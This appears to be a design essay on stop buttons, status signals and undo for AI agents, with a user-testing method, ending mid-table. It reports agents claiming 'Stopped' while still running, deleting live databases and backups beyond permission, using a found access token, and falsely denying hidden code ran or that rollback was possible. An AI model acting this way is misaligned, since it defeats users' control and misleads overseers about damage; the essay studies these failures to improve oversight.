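
*Time Scales of UX* (Nielsen, 2024) restates the three response-time limits that designers usually cite. If a computer responds within 0.1 seconds, users feel that they caused the result. Up to one second, they notice the delay but still feel in control. After about ten seconds, their attention drifts.

The figures go back to *Response time in man-computer conversational transactions* (1968), in which Miller, a behavioural scientist at IBM, set limits for 17 kinds of exchange with a computer. A key or switch should show within 0.1 seconds that someone has activated it, and most replies in the middle of a task should come within two seconds. The exchange most like a stop command is an order that changes a running operation, such as a manager switching a purchase to another supplier. The manager should learn within four seconds that the system has understood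 the order, but confirmation that the system has carried it out may take minutes.

Miller based these limits partly on conversation, where a silence of more than four seconds becomes embarrassing, and partly on how long people can hold a task in mind. He called them his "best calculated guesses" and wanted other researchers to test them in real work. Web Performance Calendar, a collection of articles for web developers, includes a sceptical review of the science behind such limits. Another article there cites a 2017 experiment by Forch and colleagues in which people using a mouse could detect delays of 65 milliseconds on average, with individual thresholds from 34 to 137 milliseconds. Many people would therefore notice a delay of 0.1 seconds, though it would hardly matter on a stop button.

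Miller meant these limits for practised users, and wrote that novices were no guide to what skilled people need. Someone stopping an agent for the first time is a novice, and may also be frightened. They could easily press again before two seconds are up, so designers should treat the limits as the slowest acceptable times.

To meet the 0.1-second limit, the first signal has to come from the user's phone, because a reply from a distant server can take over a second. That signal shows only that the phone has registered the touch. The program running the agent should acknowledge the stop itself within a second. If the phone has received no acknowledgement after two seconds, it should warn the user that the stop may not have arrived. If the agent takes more than ten seconds to halt, the user may have looked away, so the final confirmation needs a sound or a vibration.

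### Four messages

Miller pointed out that one signal can carry several messages. If a computer replies that it has started the work, the user also learns that it has received, accepted and interpreted the request. After a stop command, a user needs four messages:

1. **Received.** The program that runs the agent has the command.
2. **Stopping.** It will start nothing new, but something already under way hasn't ended.
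3. **Stopped.** Every action has ended, and none will start until the user allows it.
4. **Done before the halt.** These actions took effect, these didn't, and the outcome of these is unknown.

An interface can combine separate statements about a stop only when all of them are true. In the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, a relief valve opened as it should but then failed to close, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators took this to mean that the valve was shut, and the reactor lost cooling water for more than two hours. The plant had installed the light after the valve stuck open a year earlier.

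Coding agents can mislead people in the same way. In *Cursor Agent is acting uncontrollably after prompts are stopped*, a user complains that the agent kept changing files after a stop. A reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, explains that the Stop button ends the agent's turn, but a command already running can continue until it finishes. The user objects that the interface should make this clear rather than leave people to discover it from unexpected changes to their files.

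OpenAI's Codex treats stopping the agent and stopping its background commands as separate operations. Under a change from March 2026, *Preserve background terminals on interrupt and rename cleanup command to /stop*, interrupting the agent leaves its background commands running, and the user ends them with `/stop`. This can help a programmer who wants to correct the agent without shutting down a test server, but the screen should then show "Agent paused, one command still running", with a button to end the command.

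Sometimes two parts of a screen show conflicting information about whether an agent is running. The user in *Agent session won't terminate* saw a finished answer marked "Worked for 15s" in the chat, while the sidebar listed runs as active for 26 minutes and for two hours. Pressing Stop did nothing. A user who can't tell which display is right should assume that the agent is still working.

### When the agent writes "Stopped"

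The Cursor user who typed several requests to stop got the reply "Stopped. Waiting for your next instruction." The agent then began checking for cache files and kept running commands. An update seemed to fix the problem, but a later post reported it again in a newer version.

That sentence, like the apology from Summer Yue's agent, fits the conversation whether or not it is true, and generating it does not stop anything. The model may not even be able to stop. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that announced "I'm done responding" over a dozen times while people pressed it to leave a chat server. It replied again whenever someone new addressed it, because it had no way to block messages or halt itself.

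An agent's account of its earlier actions needs checking too. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) studied agents that could run hidden code by accident, because a planted file had the same name as a software library. The code ran in 62 trials. Only 13 of the agents' final reports mentioned the security problem, and three of those denied that the code had run, although independent logs showed that it had run 2, 6 and 19 times. The other 49 reports left the problem out, and would have been no more use than the false denials to someone trying to assess the damage.

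The status should therefore come from the program that carries out the tool calls. *Codex CLI v0.150.0* (2026), an independent guide to one release of Codex, describes part of a suitable mechanism. When the user presses Escape, Codex runs a script that has one second to finish by default and three at most. The script can write a status file, and a second program reads the file and marks the session as idle, all without involving the model.

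However, the script runs because of the interruption, so the file proves only that Codex received the command. If a background command is still running, "idle" is as misleading as the light at Three Mile Island. Joshi's Crewroom similarly logged a command as aborted while the command ran to the end. Before showing "Stopped", the program has to check that every process has ended and that nothing is waiting to start.

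### A button that stays down

The emergency button on a factory machine latches, meaning it stays down once pressed, so anyone nearby can see or feel that somebody has used it. Pressing it again does nothing, and releasing it usually takes a different movement, such as a twist.

As ISO requires, releasing the button doesn't restart the machine. In Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop & Recovery*, a guide to a walking robot, the user first makes sure people and animals are at least two metres away. The user then turns the button clockwise, returns the robot to its starting pose, reinitialises it, and checks that the emergency indicator has gone out before resuming.

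Resuming can also be too easy. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that could shut down in two ways when it detected a fault. A "suspend" required the operator to reset the whole machine, but after a "pause" the operator only had to press P, for "proceed", and could do so up to five times.

In July 1985, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine paused five seconds into a treatment. The display read "no dose", so the operator pressed P to proceed, which was standard practice. This kept happening until the fifth pause, when the machine suspended itself. A technician from the manufacturer later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, when a typical single dose was around 200.

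The display had wrongly shown the operator what the machine had done before it halted, and frequent harmless faults had made pressing P a habit. *The Operator Interface*, a companion text to the investigation, mentions a clinic that had about 40 dose-rate faults on some days. Canada's radiation regulator asked the manufacturer to make such faults trigger a full suspend. The manufacturer instead cut the number of times an operator could press P from five to three.

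One-tap resuming still makes sense for an agent Dana paused out of caution, provided the agent has a complete record of what it did. If the agent paused itself because something looked wrong, or can't confirm whether an action went through, she should have to look at the record before resuming.

A full stop should latch, so that sending a new message doesn't release it. A new message seems to have released the stop in *Codex “Stop” works, but task resumes old plan and ignores new instruction*. The user pressed Escape, saw the work stop and typed new constraints, but the agent went back to its old plan. The latch should also hold for scheduled jobs and helper agents, and releasing it should make the assistant ready for instructions without restarting the old job. While the latch is on, it should block tool calls but not conversation, because Dana may want to ask the assistant what went wrong.

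### Sound, light, vibration and text

Miller allowed 1 to 1.5 seconds for a user to shift attention from the keyboard to the display. Someone whose phone is on the other side of the kitchen needs longer. The table compares signals by how they work because the right combination for a stop command still needs testing.

| Signal | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Anyone in earshot, wherever they are looking | Deaf people, anyone in a noisy place, and owners of silenced phones | Announcing that the agent has stopped, or that the stop has failed |
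| Light | Anyone facing the device, including deaf people | Blind people and anyone whose phone is in a pocket; colour alone also fails some colour-blind people | Showing that the agent is still stopped |
| Vibration | Anyone holding or wearing the device, including people who can neither see nor hear | People who have put the phone down | Responding to the press itself |
| Text | Anyone who can read the screen or use a screen reader or braille display | People who can't look or don't know the language | Listing what the agent did |

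The messages "stopped" and "stop failed" matter most, so each should use at least two kinds of signal, and the two messages should be impossible to confuse. One long vibration could mean that the agent has stopped, and several short ones could mean that it hasn't. If a speaker announces the stop, the agent program should first check for itself that the agent has stopped, then play a fixed recording, without involving the model.

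Too many signals can hide the important one. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident at Three Mile Island, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. An assistant should hold back its other notifications until the user has seen the result of the stop.

### One stop, second by second

Suppose Dana presses pause on her lock screen while the assistant is sending its 60th message. The assistant runs on a server and sends each message in a separate tool call. The times are reasonable targets for a good connection.

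| Time | What has happened | What Dana sees, hears or feels | Source of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | She touches the button | Nothing yet | None |
| 0.05 s | The phone registers the touch | A short buzz, and "Sending stop" on the button | The phone |
| 0.4 s | The agent program has the command and has blocked further messages | "Stop received. One message still going out." | The agent program |
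| 0.6 s | She taps again, to be sure | Another short buzz; nothing else changes | The phone |
| 1.1 s | The mail service has accepted the 60th message, and the program has checked that nothing is running or waiting | A long buzz, a tone and "Stopped" | The agent program |
| 1.2 s | The program has counted the entries in its log | "60 of 200 messages sent, 140 not sent", with the names | The log |

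At 0.4 seconds the screen combines "received" and "stopping" because both are true by then. It doesn't show "Stopped" until the program has checked. The program waits up to two seconds after receiving the stop for the mail service to answer. If no answer comes, the screen shows "Stopped. 59 messages sent, 1 uncertain."

If Dana's train has entered a tunnel, the sequence ends after the first buzz. Two seconds after her tap, the phone should buzz several times quickly and show "Stop not confirmed. Messages may still be going out." It should keep sending the command until the program replies, then show her how many messages went out in the meantime. The developer can limit that number by making the agent program pause whenever it loses contact with her phone during a job it can't reverse.

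## Undoing what was done before the stop

Dana's phone now shows that 60 clients have the message about her father's operation. A quicker stop would have lowered that number, but some agents do all their damage before anyone can react. The outcome then depends on how much of the damage someone can undo.

### Three deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent deleted a live company database with thousands of entries during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything.

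According to Lemkin's posts, quoted in the AI Incident Database, the agent told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, but the rollback worked. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, so it is unclear how he did it. Replit's chief executive said the company had backups. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes that statement but also says there was no way to roll back the changes, repeating the agent's false claim after it had been corrected.

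Someone who believes such an answer may give up, or may start rebuilding in the same place and overwrite what is left. So the list of available backups should come from the system that stores them, just as the word "Stopped" should come from the program that runs the tool calls.

The nine-second deletion happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database and its backups with a single request, causing a 30-hour outage.

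Abdelwahab, writing for PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, explains that people who deleted data through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. The agent used an access token it had found on the disk to send its request through the interface for programs. Deletions there ran immediately and had no undo option, even though programs can act faster than people. Railway has since recovered the data and now holds deletions for 48 hours on both routes.

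In February 2026 the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when the agent destroyed a database holding years of course data. According to Fortune (2026), a setup mistake on a new laptop had made the live system look safe to delete. Grigorev writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that he paid Amazon Web Services for faster support around midnight. Half an hour later, its staff confirmed that they had a snapshot, a saved copy of the database. He had everything back by about ten the next evening, including 1,943,200 rows in one table.

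All three recovered their data because the hosting company still had a copy, but users can't count on that. The agent that wiped a drive partition instead of a cache left little to recover.

### What people want from undo

*Reflections on Undo* describes an influential 1984 model of undo by Archer, Conway and Schneider, which treats a session as a script of commands. The program keeps a history of everything the user has done, a list of the commands now in effect, and a list of commands waiting to run. Undo moves a command from the list in effect to the waiting list, and redo moves it back. Neither removes anything from the history. An agent's log should also keep every action, so that Dana can still see an action after she has undone it.

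*Giving undo attention* (Abowd and Dix, 1992) looked at what users need from undo as well as how it works. *Alas I am Undone*, citing that paper, explains that undo is the user's intention to recover from an error, while the undo function returns the system to an earlier state. The function can do this without fixing the error. If Dana deletes the 60 messages from her "sent" folder, her phone looks as it did before, but her clients still know about the operation.

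Users also can't always predict what undo will reverse. *Dealing with Undo* gives the example of someone who types a word, scrolls down and presses undo. Undo could reverse the typing or the scrolling. With an agent, it could reverse the last tool call or the whole job, so the button should name what it will reverse, as in "Undo 14 file renames".

*Backtracking Events as Indicators of Usability Problems in Creation-Oriented Applications* (Akers, Jeffries and colleagues, 2012) reports a study of when people press undo. The researchers gave 35 people a 15-minute task in the 3D drawing program SketchUp. They then cut a video clip of about 20 seconds around each undo, or a longer one if several came close together. This produced 139 clips, about one for every four minutes of work.

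Every undo clip that was clear enough to judge showed a usability problem. Erasing was a much weaker sign of one, because 63 of the 103 usable erase clips showed none. *Undo and Erase Events as Indicators of Usability Problems*, an earlier paper on the same experiment, adds that one user pressed undo after a command that had changed nothing, to make sure.

Participants could also report problems by pressing a button, but often didn't. In 30 of the 52 cases where they gave a reason, they blamed themselves rather than the software. An agent's developer will therefore learn more from counting undos than from waiting for complaints. However, the count also includes undos by people who are experimenting, and it misses people who never find the undo button.

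People also often take back messages. *Tweets are forever* (Almuhimedi, Wilson and colleagues, 2013) reports on 1.6 million tweets that a group of 292,000 users deleted in one week. That is an average of between five and six per person, although a few heavy deleters may account for much of the total.

In SketchUp, people could see a mistake on the screen and usually seem to have pressed undo within seconds. People may not discover an agent's mistake until days later, after the agent and its user have both done other work that the user wants to keep.

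### Undoing one action out of four

Suppose Dana's assistant tidies her files in four actions:

- A: it creates a folder called "Old".
- B: it corrects a spelling mistake in her CV.
- C: it moves her holiday photos into "Old".
- D: it renames a spreadsheet.

The next day Dana decides she doesn't want the folder. Prakash and Knister (1992) describe several kinds of undo. The simplest reverses only the latest action, so it would just restore the spreadsheet's old name. Linear undo works backwards through the list, reversing D, C, B and then A. This removes the folder, but also the spelling correction and the spreadsheet's new name.

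Selective undo lets her pick one action to reverse. Undoing B alone is easy because nothing else depends on it. Undoing A alone is dangerous because it would delete the folder that now holds her photos. The program should detect this and offer to reverse C and A together, with a message such as "This will also move 340 photos back".

An agent and its user are like two people editing the same document. *A framework for undoing actions in collaborative systems*, by Prakash and Knister, describes a way for each person to undo their own changes, though a conflict with someone else's changes may prevent an undo.

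*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested what happens when a program ignores such conflicts. The researchers changed a text file as an agent would, added a later edit by someone else, and then tried to undo the agent's change. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased the later work every time. A merge, which removes only the agent's edit, kept the later work if it was in a different paragraph. If both edits were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

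The same problem occurred in a database. Deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had since added to it. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check that only compared those two states would have passed. These small, hand-picked tests show how an undo can fail, but not how often it does.

### Asking first or undoing afterwards

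Many agents ask for confirmation before they act, so Dana has to answer before she has seen any result. She can decide whether to undo an action after seeing what it did.

MIT's *Lecture 7 Safety* distinguishes mistakes, in which someone chooses the wrong action, from slips, in which they intend the right action but carry it out wrongly, often because they aren't paying attention. Confirmation prompts do little to prevent either, because someone making a mistake still believes the action is right when the prompt appears, and someone who isn't paying attention may not read it.

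People also seem to get used to prompts. In Anthropic's experiment with a planted dangerous command, testers who had already answered many prompts were much less likely to refuse the command. They may have learned to click through, but tiredness or growing trust in the agent could have the same effect.

Prompts can take more time than they save. As a rough example, suppose one action in a thousand is harmful and would waste 120 minutes of Dana's time. If she spends three seconds on each prompt, a thousand prompts take 50 minutes. If she refuses the harmful action 13.6% of the time, the overall rate in Anthropic's experiment, the prompts save her about 16 minutes on average. An undo that takes ten minutes to use would save her 110 minutes, provided she notices the harm in time.

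If the agent asks only before the 50 actions she can't undo, the prompts take two and a half minutes in total, and she may read them more carefully because there are fewer.

However, making more actions reversible won't always reduce the number of prompts. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules, which require a prompt before any action that is hard to reverse, to recordings of 1,209 harmless jobs. The rules would have produced 1,904 prompts, or about 1.6 per job. Saving a copy before changing a file would have removed only one of them. The recordings included few file edits, so saving copies might remove more prompts for an agent that mostly works on documents.

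### Holding an action back

Gmail's "Undo Send" holds each message for 5 to 30 seconds, depending on the user's settings. Pressing "Undo" in that time cancels the sending, but it doesn't retrieve a message that has already gone out. This kind of delay is attractive for actions that nobody can reverse, because the user can cancel them before they happen.

A delay by itself would not have helped Dana. Suppose her assistant held each message for 30 seconds. The messages would still go out every two seconds, starting half a minute later. The client's reply that first warned her would also come half a minute later, so 60 clients would still have the message by the time she pressed stop.

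The delay helps if she gets a warning while it is running. If her phone buzzes and shows "Sending to 200 people in 30 seconds" with a cancel button, she can stop the job before anybody receives anything.

How long the hold should last depends on how long people take to notice the problem and act. In the earlier example of an agent deleting emails, the user needed 20 seconds to notice and five to decide and act, so a 30-second hold would be just long enough and a ten-second one too short. Someone who starts a job and puts their phone in a bag needs hours. Railway's 48 hours seems about right for a database, since the owner may be asleep or away for a day.

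Some actions can't wait. A message saying "I'm locked out, please come" is little use an hour later, and a person who has published private photos by accident wants them deleted at once. The user, but not the agent, should be able to skip the hold in such cases. As PocketOS found, a hold also has to cover every way of taking the action. When the user presses stop, any action still on hold should stay on hold until the user decides what to do with it.

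### Snapshots, logs and compensating actions

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's own context from the outside world. A program can always restore an earlier context by cutting off the end of the text, but it can only partly undo changes to the outside world.

Rolling back the context alone can cause new harm. If the program returns the conversation to a point before the agent paid Dana's rent, the model has no record of the payment and may request it again. ACRFence, a system that Waghmare and Sufi cite, records irreversible effects to limit what an agent may retry after a rollback. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a program that restores the context and the agent's working environment together. It also keeps information from the abandoned attempt for the agent to use in its next one.

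The simplest way to restore the environment is a **snapshot**, a copy that the program saves before the agent acts. Restoring it doesn't require working out what the agent did, but it returns everything to its earlier state, which is how Waghmare and Sufi's tests lost the later edits. The copy must be stored where the agent can't delete it.

An **action log** allows a more selective undo. As the program takes each action, it must record what it would need to reverse it, such as a file's old name and location. If the log contains only "deleted three files" and nobody has kept their contents, the program can't restore them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability in the systems it covered, and that reversing effects on the outside world was rarer still.

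A **compensating action** makes up for an earlier one without erasing it, as a refund does for a payment. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that build on related ideas:

- SagaLLM prepares compensating actions when it plans a job and runs them in reverse order if the job fails.
- STRATUS has an "undo agent" that keeps a stack of the actions taken. A score for the severity of the problem determines whether to keep or reverse each group of them.

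Reverse order matters for the same reason it did with Dana's files, where the photos have to be moved out of the folder before the folder is removed. Even a successful compensation can leave some effects in place. A refund may take a week, the bank may keep a fee, and a hotel may have turned away another guest before Dana cancelled her room.

No one can make a client forget a message or make a disclosed secret private again. *Human-Computer Interaction*, by Dix, Finlay and colleagues, calls the alternative forward recovery: accepting the current state and working from there towards the one you want. Its example is a house of cards that falls when the builder sneezes and has to be rebuilt. If an agent discloses a password, the password's owner can change it so that the disclosed one no longer works. Dana can send a short apology to the 60 people listed in the log. The assistant could draft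 it, but she should check the list before the assistant sends anything.

### What current products restore

Undo features differ in what they reverse, and the button's name rarely makes this clear. According to Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack, a rollback reverts the whole development environment, including the user's edits, the agent's edits, database changes and the conversation. Someone who rolls back an afternoon's work to remove one bad change also loses the good changes.

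Railway can restore a deleted volume, the storage that holds a database, but that doesn't help with every deletion inside the database. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted a set of tables asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. Both losses would look like missing data to the customer, but the reply was that they were "two very different scenarios", because Railway's safeguards apply to the volume.

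Before Railway changed its rules, whether a deletion could be undone also depended on how it was requested. In *Postgress volume lost*, another customer asked about a volume deleted on 13 April 2026. An employee answered that the request had come through the API, the interface that programs use, so the deletion was immediate and permanent.

Even closing a browser tab can't always be undone. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web pages, closed the tabs and reopened them with the browser's own restore command. Text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in an editor with formatting, like the ones many email services use, didn't come back in any of the three. If an agent tidying Dana's tabs closed one containing a half-written letter, whether she could recover it would depend on her browser and on how the website saves drafts.

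### Letting the agent clean up

An agent could also try to repair the damage itself. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) tests whether agents that operate a computer can return it to an earlier state without a snapshot or other outside help. In one example, an agent successfully tidies a directory but silently overwrites files the user wanted to keep. An agent needs to restore the earlier state and then continue reliably from it, which the paper treats as separate abilities.

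Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, asked what people want from a repair. In their main study, 230 people read about harm that an agent had caused and made 1,130 comparisons between pairs of plans for dealing with it. They tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted repairs to ones that were thorough or would prevent a repeat. But when two people judged the same pair, they agreed only slightly more often than chance (a score of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

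They then built 50 tasks in which an agent had to repair damage on a working computer. In one, the agent had shared a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a public chat channel. It deleted the message, checked that only the accounting team had access, shared the file in the right channel and told people what had happened. It couldn't do anything about colleagues who might already have opened the file.

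The researchers also trained a small model on the 1,130 comparisons and used it to choose among ten repair plans. They estimate that people would prefer the resulting repairs to those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone about 67% of the time. This measures preference, and a preferred repair may still have failed. The tasks also told the agent that harm had occurred, whereas in practice somebody has to notice it first.

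Because people disagree so much, an assistant should offer a small repair and let the user ask for more. It should not start the repair on its own, because it has just made a serious error and may be wrong about whether it can undo it, as Lemkin's agent was. The user should halt the assistant first, or it may add new damage during the repair.

Li and colleagues also warn that being able to recover from harm could weaken the incentive to prevent it. A developer who has built a good undo may be tempted to let the agent do more without asking.

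### Sorting an agent's actions

Waghmare and Sufi divide tool calls into five classes, ranging from actions that change nothing, which the agent may take freely, to irreversible actions, which it may never take without authorisation. Three simpler groups are enough for a developer to start with: actions to reverse afterwards, actions to delay, and actions that need approval first.

1. List every tool call the agent can make that changes something. Separate uses that differ in their effects, such as sharing a file with one colleague and sharing it with anyone who has the link.
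2. Ask whether anyone else will see the result or act on it. If so, go to step 5, because a saved copy can't undo that.
3. Check that the program can save everything the action will change, in a place the agent can't delete, and that the user can restore it without anyone's help.
4. Test the undo. Carry out the action, make a later change by hand, and then undo the action. If its effects disappear and the later change survives, the action is **reversible**. The agent can take it and tell the user afterwards.
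5. Ask whether the action can wait. If waiting costs little and the user is likely to see a warning in time, it is **delayable**.
6. Everything else **needs prior approval**, including any action that nobody has sorted. If a compensating action exists at a known cost, the user can approve a budget in advance instead.

For Dana's assistant, the result might look like this:

| Action | Group | Safeguard |
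|---|---|---|
| Renaming a file | Reversible | The log keeps the old name |
| Deleting a private photo | Reversible | The photo goes to a bin that the agent can't empty |
| Texting one sister | Delayable | A 30-second hold, with a notice and a cancel button |
| Deleting a database | Delayable | A 48-hour hold on every route |
| Booking a hotel room with free cancellation | Needs approval | Dana can set a spending limit in advance |
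| Messaging 200 clients | Needs approval | Dana sees the text and the number of recipients |
| Sending someone a password | Needs approval | Dana sees who will receive it |

Texting a sister and messaging 200 clients use the same tool, so the program has to check the recipients as well as the tool's name.

People will sort some actions differently. When Sufi reviewed 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed, only 75 ratings matched the draft list and 67 were stricter. A second person should therefore sort the list independently, and the developer should use the stricter answer until they have settled the difference. Labels from the tools' makers are a useful start but not enough on their own. The standard labels in MCP, a common protocol for connecting tools to agents, put 118 of 481 tools in a different class from the draft list. They also can't show that a compensating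 action exists.

An action can change groups while the agent is working. Deleting a photo needs approval if the disk is full and the program can't save a copy. Looking up a web page can become risky once the agent has read private files, because the request can leak information. Waghmare and Sufi's program asks before such a request unless the destination is on an approved list.

They checked this rule against recordings of agents that an attacker had manipulated. In all 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action, the program would have asked before that action. A rule that asks only before changes would have done so in 18. The program would have asked in the other 11 because it treats web visits as possible leaks. In the 1,209 harmless jobs, it would have asked only nine more times than the simpler rule.

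## Testing the stop on people who have never used it

A developer can test much of a stop without users. For example, a script can press the button a thousand times and measure how long the machine takes to halt each time. But only tests with people who have never used the button can show whether they would notice a fault, find the button and know whether it had worked.

### One chance per person

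The first attempt is the one to measure, since few users will ever need a second. Each participant can provide only one first attempt, because afterwards they know what a fault looks like and which control works, and they expect another fault. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* warns that people who face the same few failures repeatedly may become highly practised at handling them. Most of the drivers Pollard and colleagues tested failed the first time and succeeded the second, so a test that counted only second attempts would have passed a control that most people couldn't use the first time.

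Untrained people can do well if the design guides them. In *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, Beckers, Fries and colleagues (2005) tested how well 236 first-year medical students could use a defibrillator, which delivers an electric shock to restore a normal heartbeat, on a dummy. An experimenter told each student that the patient was unconscious and not breathing, and that the device might help. With only the device's voice prompts and pictures as guidance, 96% delivered a shock, after 81 seconds on average. A week later, after a 15-minute lecture but no further practice, they took 57 seconds on average.

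The students were about 20 years old on average. They also had the device in front of them and knew there was an emergency, so the test didn't show whether they could notice a fault or find a control. An announced test of a stop has the same gap. The procedure in *Towards Cognitive Robots That People Accept in Their Home* (2022) instructs participants to click a red stop button if a robot seems unsafe or likely to fail. That suits a study of trust, but it tells people in advance that something may go wrong and what to press.

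Comparing two designs requires a separate group of people for each. In *Impact of different methods to activate the pediatric mode*, Hansen, Løfgren and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 90 adults to one of three defibrillators. One switched to the children's setting with a button, one with a special key and one with a change of electrodes.

### Running the test

1. Recruit people who have never used the agent, and give them only the instructions that an ordinary new user gets.
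2. Give them an everyday task on a sealed copy of the system, with invented contacts. They might ask the assistant to invite three friends to lunch, then answer some questions on another screen while it works.
3. Let the agent work properly for a while, then start the fault without warning. In this example, it begins inviting all 200 contacts, one every two seconds.
4. Record everything people try, including shouting at the phone, closing the app and asking the experimenter for help. The experimenter replies only, "Do what you would do at home."
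5. Let the fault run until the participant stops it or all 200 invitations have gone.
6. Ask what participants think happened and whether the agent is still doing anything. Only then explain the test.

Testing with a fault in the first few minutes makes a design look better than it is. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), people watched an automated system that failed once in a 30-minute session. In two of the three versions of the task, more people noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. The timing should also vary between participants. In *Effects of an Unexpected and Expected Event on Older Adults’ Autonomic Arousal*, people took six automated car journeys, with one unexpected stop on the second journey for some and the fifth for others.

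The developer should test an obvious fault on one group of people and a quiet fault on another. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced defects. Participants readily identified the faulty work when a check visibly failed, but when nothing signalled the defect, they often missed it while feeling highly confident. The quiet fault is needed to test whether the display gives people a reason to use the stop control, because an obvious fault mainly tests the control itself.

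### Surprise without harm

The test depends on surprise, but it needs very little lying. The consent form for *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) told people that "we will not describe all study details up front" and promised an explanation at the end. This is more honest than the cover story used for *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026), in which researchers told participants that they were studying design preferences when they were measuring respect for copyright. The experimenter can truthfully describe a stop test as a study of how people use an assistant, but shouldn't claim that the assistant is reliable, because that would be false and would make people slower to suspect it.

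Nothing the agent does should reach the outside world. In the *ScrapeBench* (2026) study, participants could click a button that seemed to copy data from a live website but only displayed a page the researchers had saved earlier. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes giving participants fictional personal information to use. With a robot, the fault should be too slow and soft to hurt anyone, and the experimenter should hold a second stop.

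The steady stream of invitations creates time pressure. The experimenter can add to it by offering a small bonus and saying beforehand that wrong messages will reduce it. The screen shouldn't show the bonus falling, since that would reveal the fault. Everyone should receive the full amount afterwards. As in the driving simulators, people may still be calmer than in a real emergency.

Participants must be free to leave at any time. If someone says "I want to stop", the experimenter should assume they mean the study and ask them to confirm.

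After the session, the experimenter should first ask whether anything seemed staged. *SusBench* (2025) describes a study of manipulative websites in which four participants (13.8%), when asked this, said they had suspected it. The developer should report the results both with and without such people. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes revealing the truth in stages to record people's original beliefs before the explanation changed them.

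The experimenter then explains that the fault was deliberate and that no messages went out, and shows how the stop works. Anyone who failed should be told that the test was of the design, not of them. A good model is the study in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), in which a chatbot had given people bad security advice. The researchers corrected the advice and then asked for consent again. If people refused, the researchers deleted their data and still paid them in full. An ethics committee should approve the plan beforehand. If the participant is a child, a parent should know about the fault in advance and agree not to mention it.

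### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Share who stop the agent | People who end the unwanted activity within a set time, divided by everyone who faced the fault |
| Time to first attempt | From the first unwanted action to the start of the first attempt, with people who never tried listed separately |
| First method tried | Button, typed message, speech, closing the app, asking for help, or nothing |
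| Failed attempts | Attempts per person that did not end the activity |
| Stop latency | From the start of the stop command to the end of the last unwanted action, for each method |
| Harm before the halt | Unwanted actions that took effect, counted from the system's log |
| False stops | People who halted the agent while it was working properly |
| Correct belief | Whether the person's answer to "Is it still doing anything?" matches the log |

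People may disagree with the developer about what counts as harm. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a simulated assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went too far. For each action that ran, participants later chose "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". Offering the same choices after a stop test would show whether the fault in the test bothers anyone.

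To count false stops, the developer needs a second group who do the same task with no fault. In the driving simulation in *Under pressure*, nobody took over the car when it worked properly, while six drivers did after a silent failure and nine after an obvious one. Some stops without a fault are still sensible. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports that people sometimes halt an agent to prevent a mistake, especially one they couldn't reverse. The experimenter should therefore ask people why they stopped the machine before counting the stop as false.

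### How many people

Suppose 30 people take the test and all of them stop the agent. If the stop really failed 10% of the time, the chance of 30 successes in a row would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If it failed 5% of the time, the chance would be 21%, which is far too high to rule out. In general, when *n* people all succeed, the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is

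1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n*.

For 30 people this gives 9.5%, so a perfect score still allows a true failure rate near 10%.

To show that at least 95% of users would succeed, the developer needs to test enough people that a stop with a 95% success rate would pass by luck no more than 5% of the time. With such a stop, the chance that everyone succeeds is 5.1% for 58 people (0.95⁵⁸) and 4.8% for 59 (0.95⁵⁹), so the smallest adequate test has 59 people, all of whom must succeed.

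This is hard on good designs, because a single failure sinks them. A larger test can allow a failure or two and still show the same thing:

| Participants | Failures allowed | Chance that a stop with 99% success passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% |

The developer has to choose a row before starting. Testing 59 people and then adding another 34 if exactly one fails would raise the chance of passing a stop with a 95% success rate from about 5% to 7.5%. The arithmetic also assumes that participants resemble the real users, so 59 successes among students would show only that students can stop the agent.

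### One result, worked through

Suppose the developer of Dana's assistant decides beforehand that all 59 participants must stop the invitations within a minute, and tests another 30 people with no fault present.

| First thing tried | People | Stopped it within a minute | Didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
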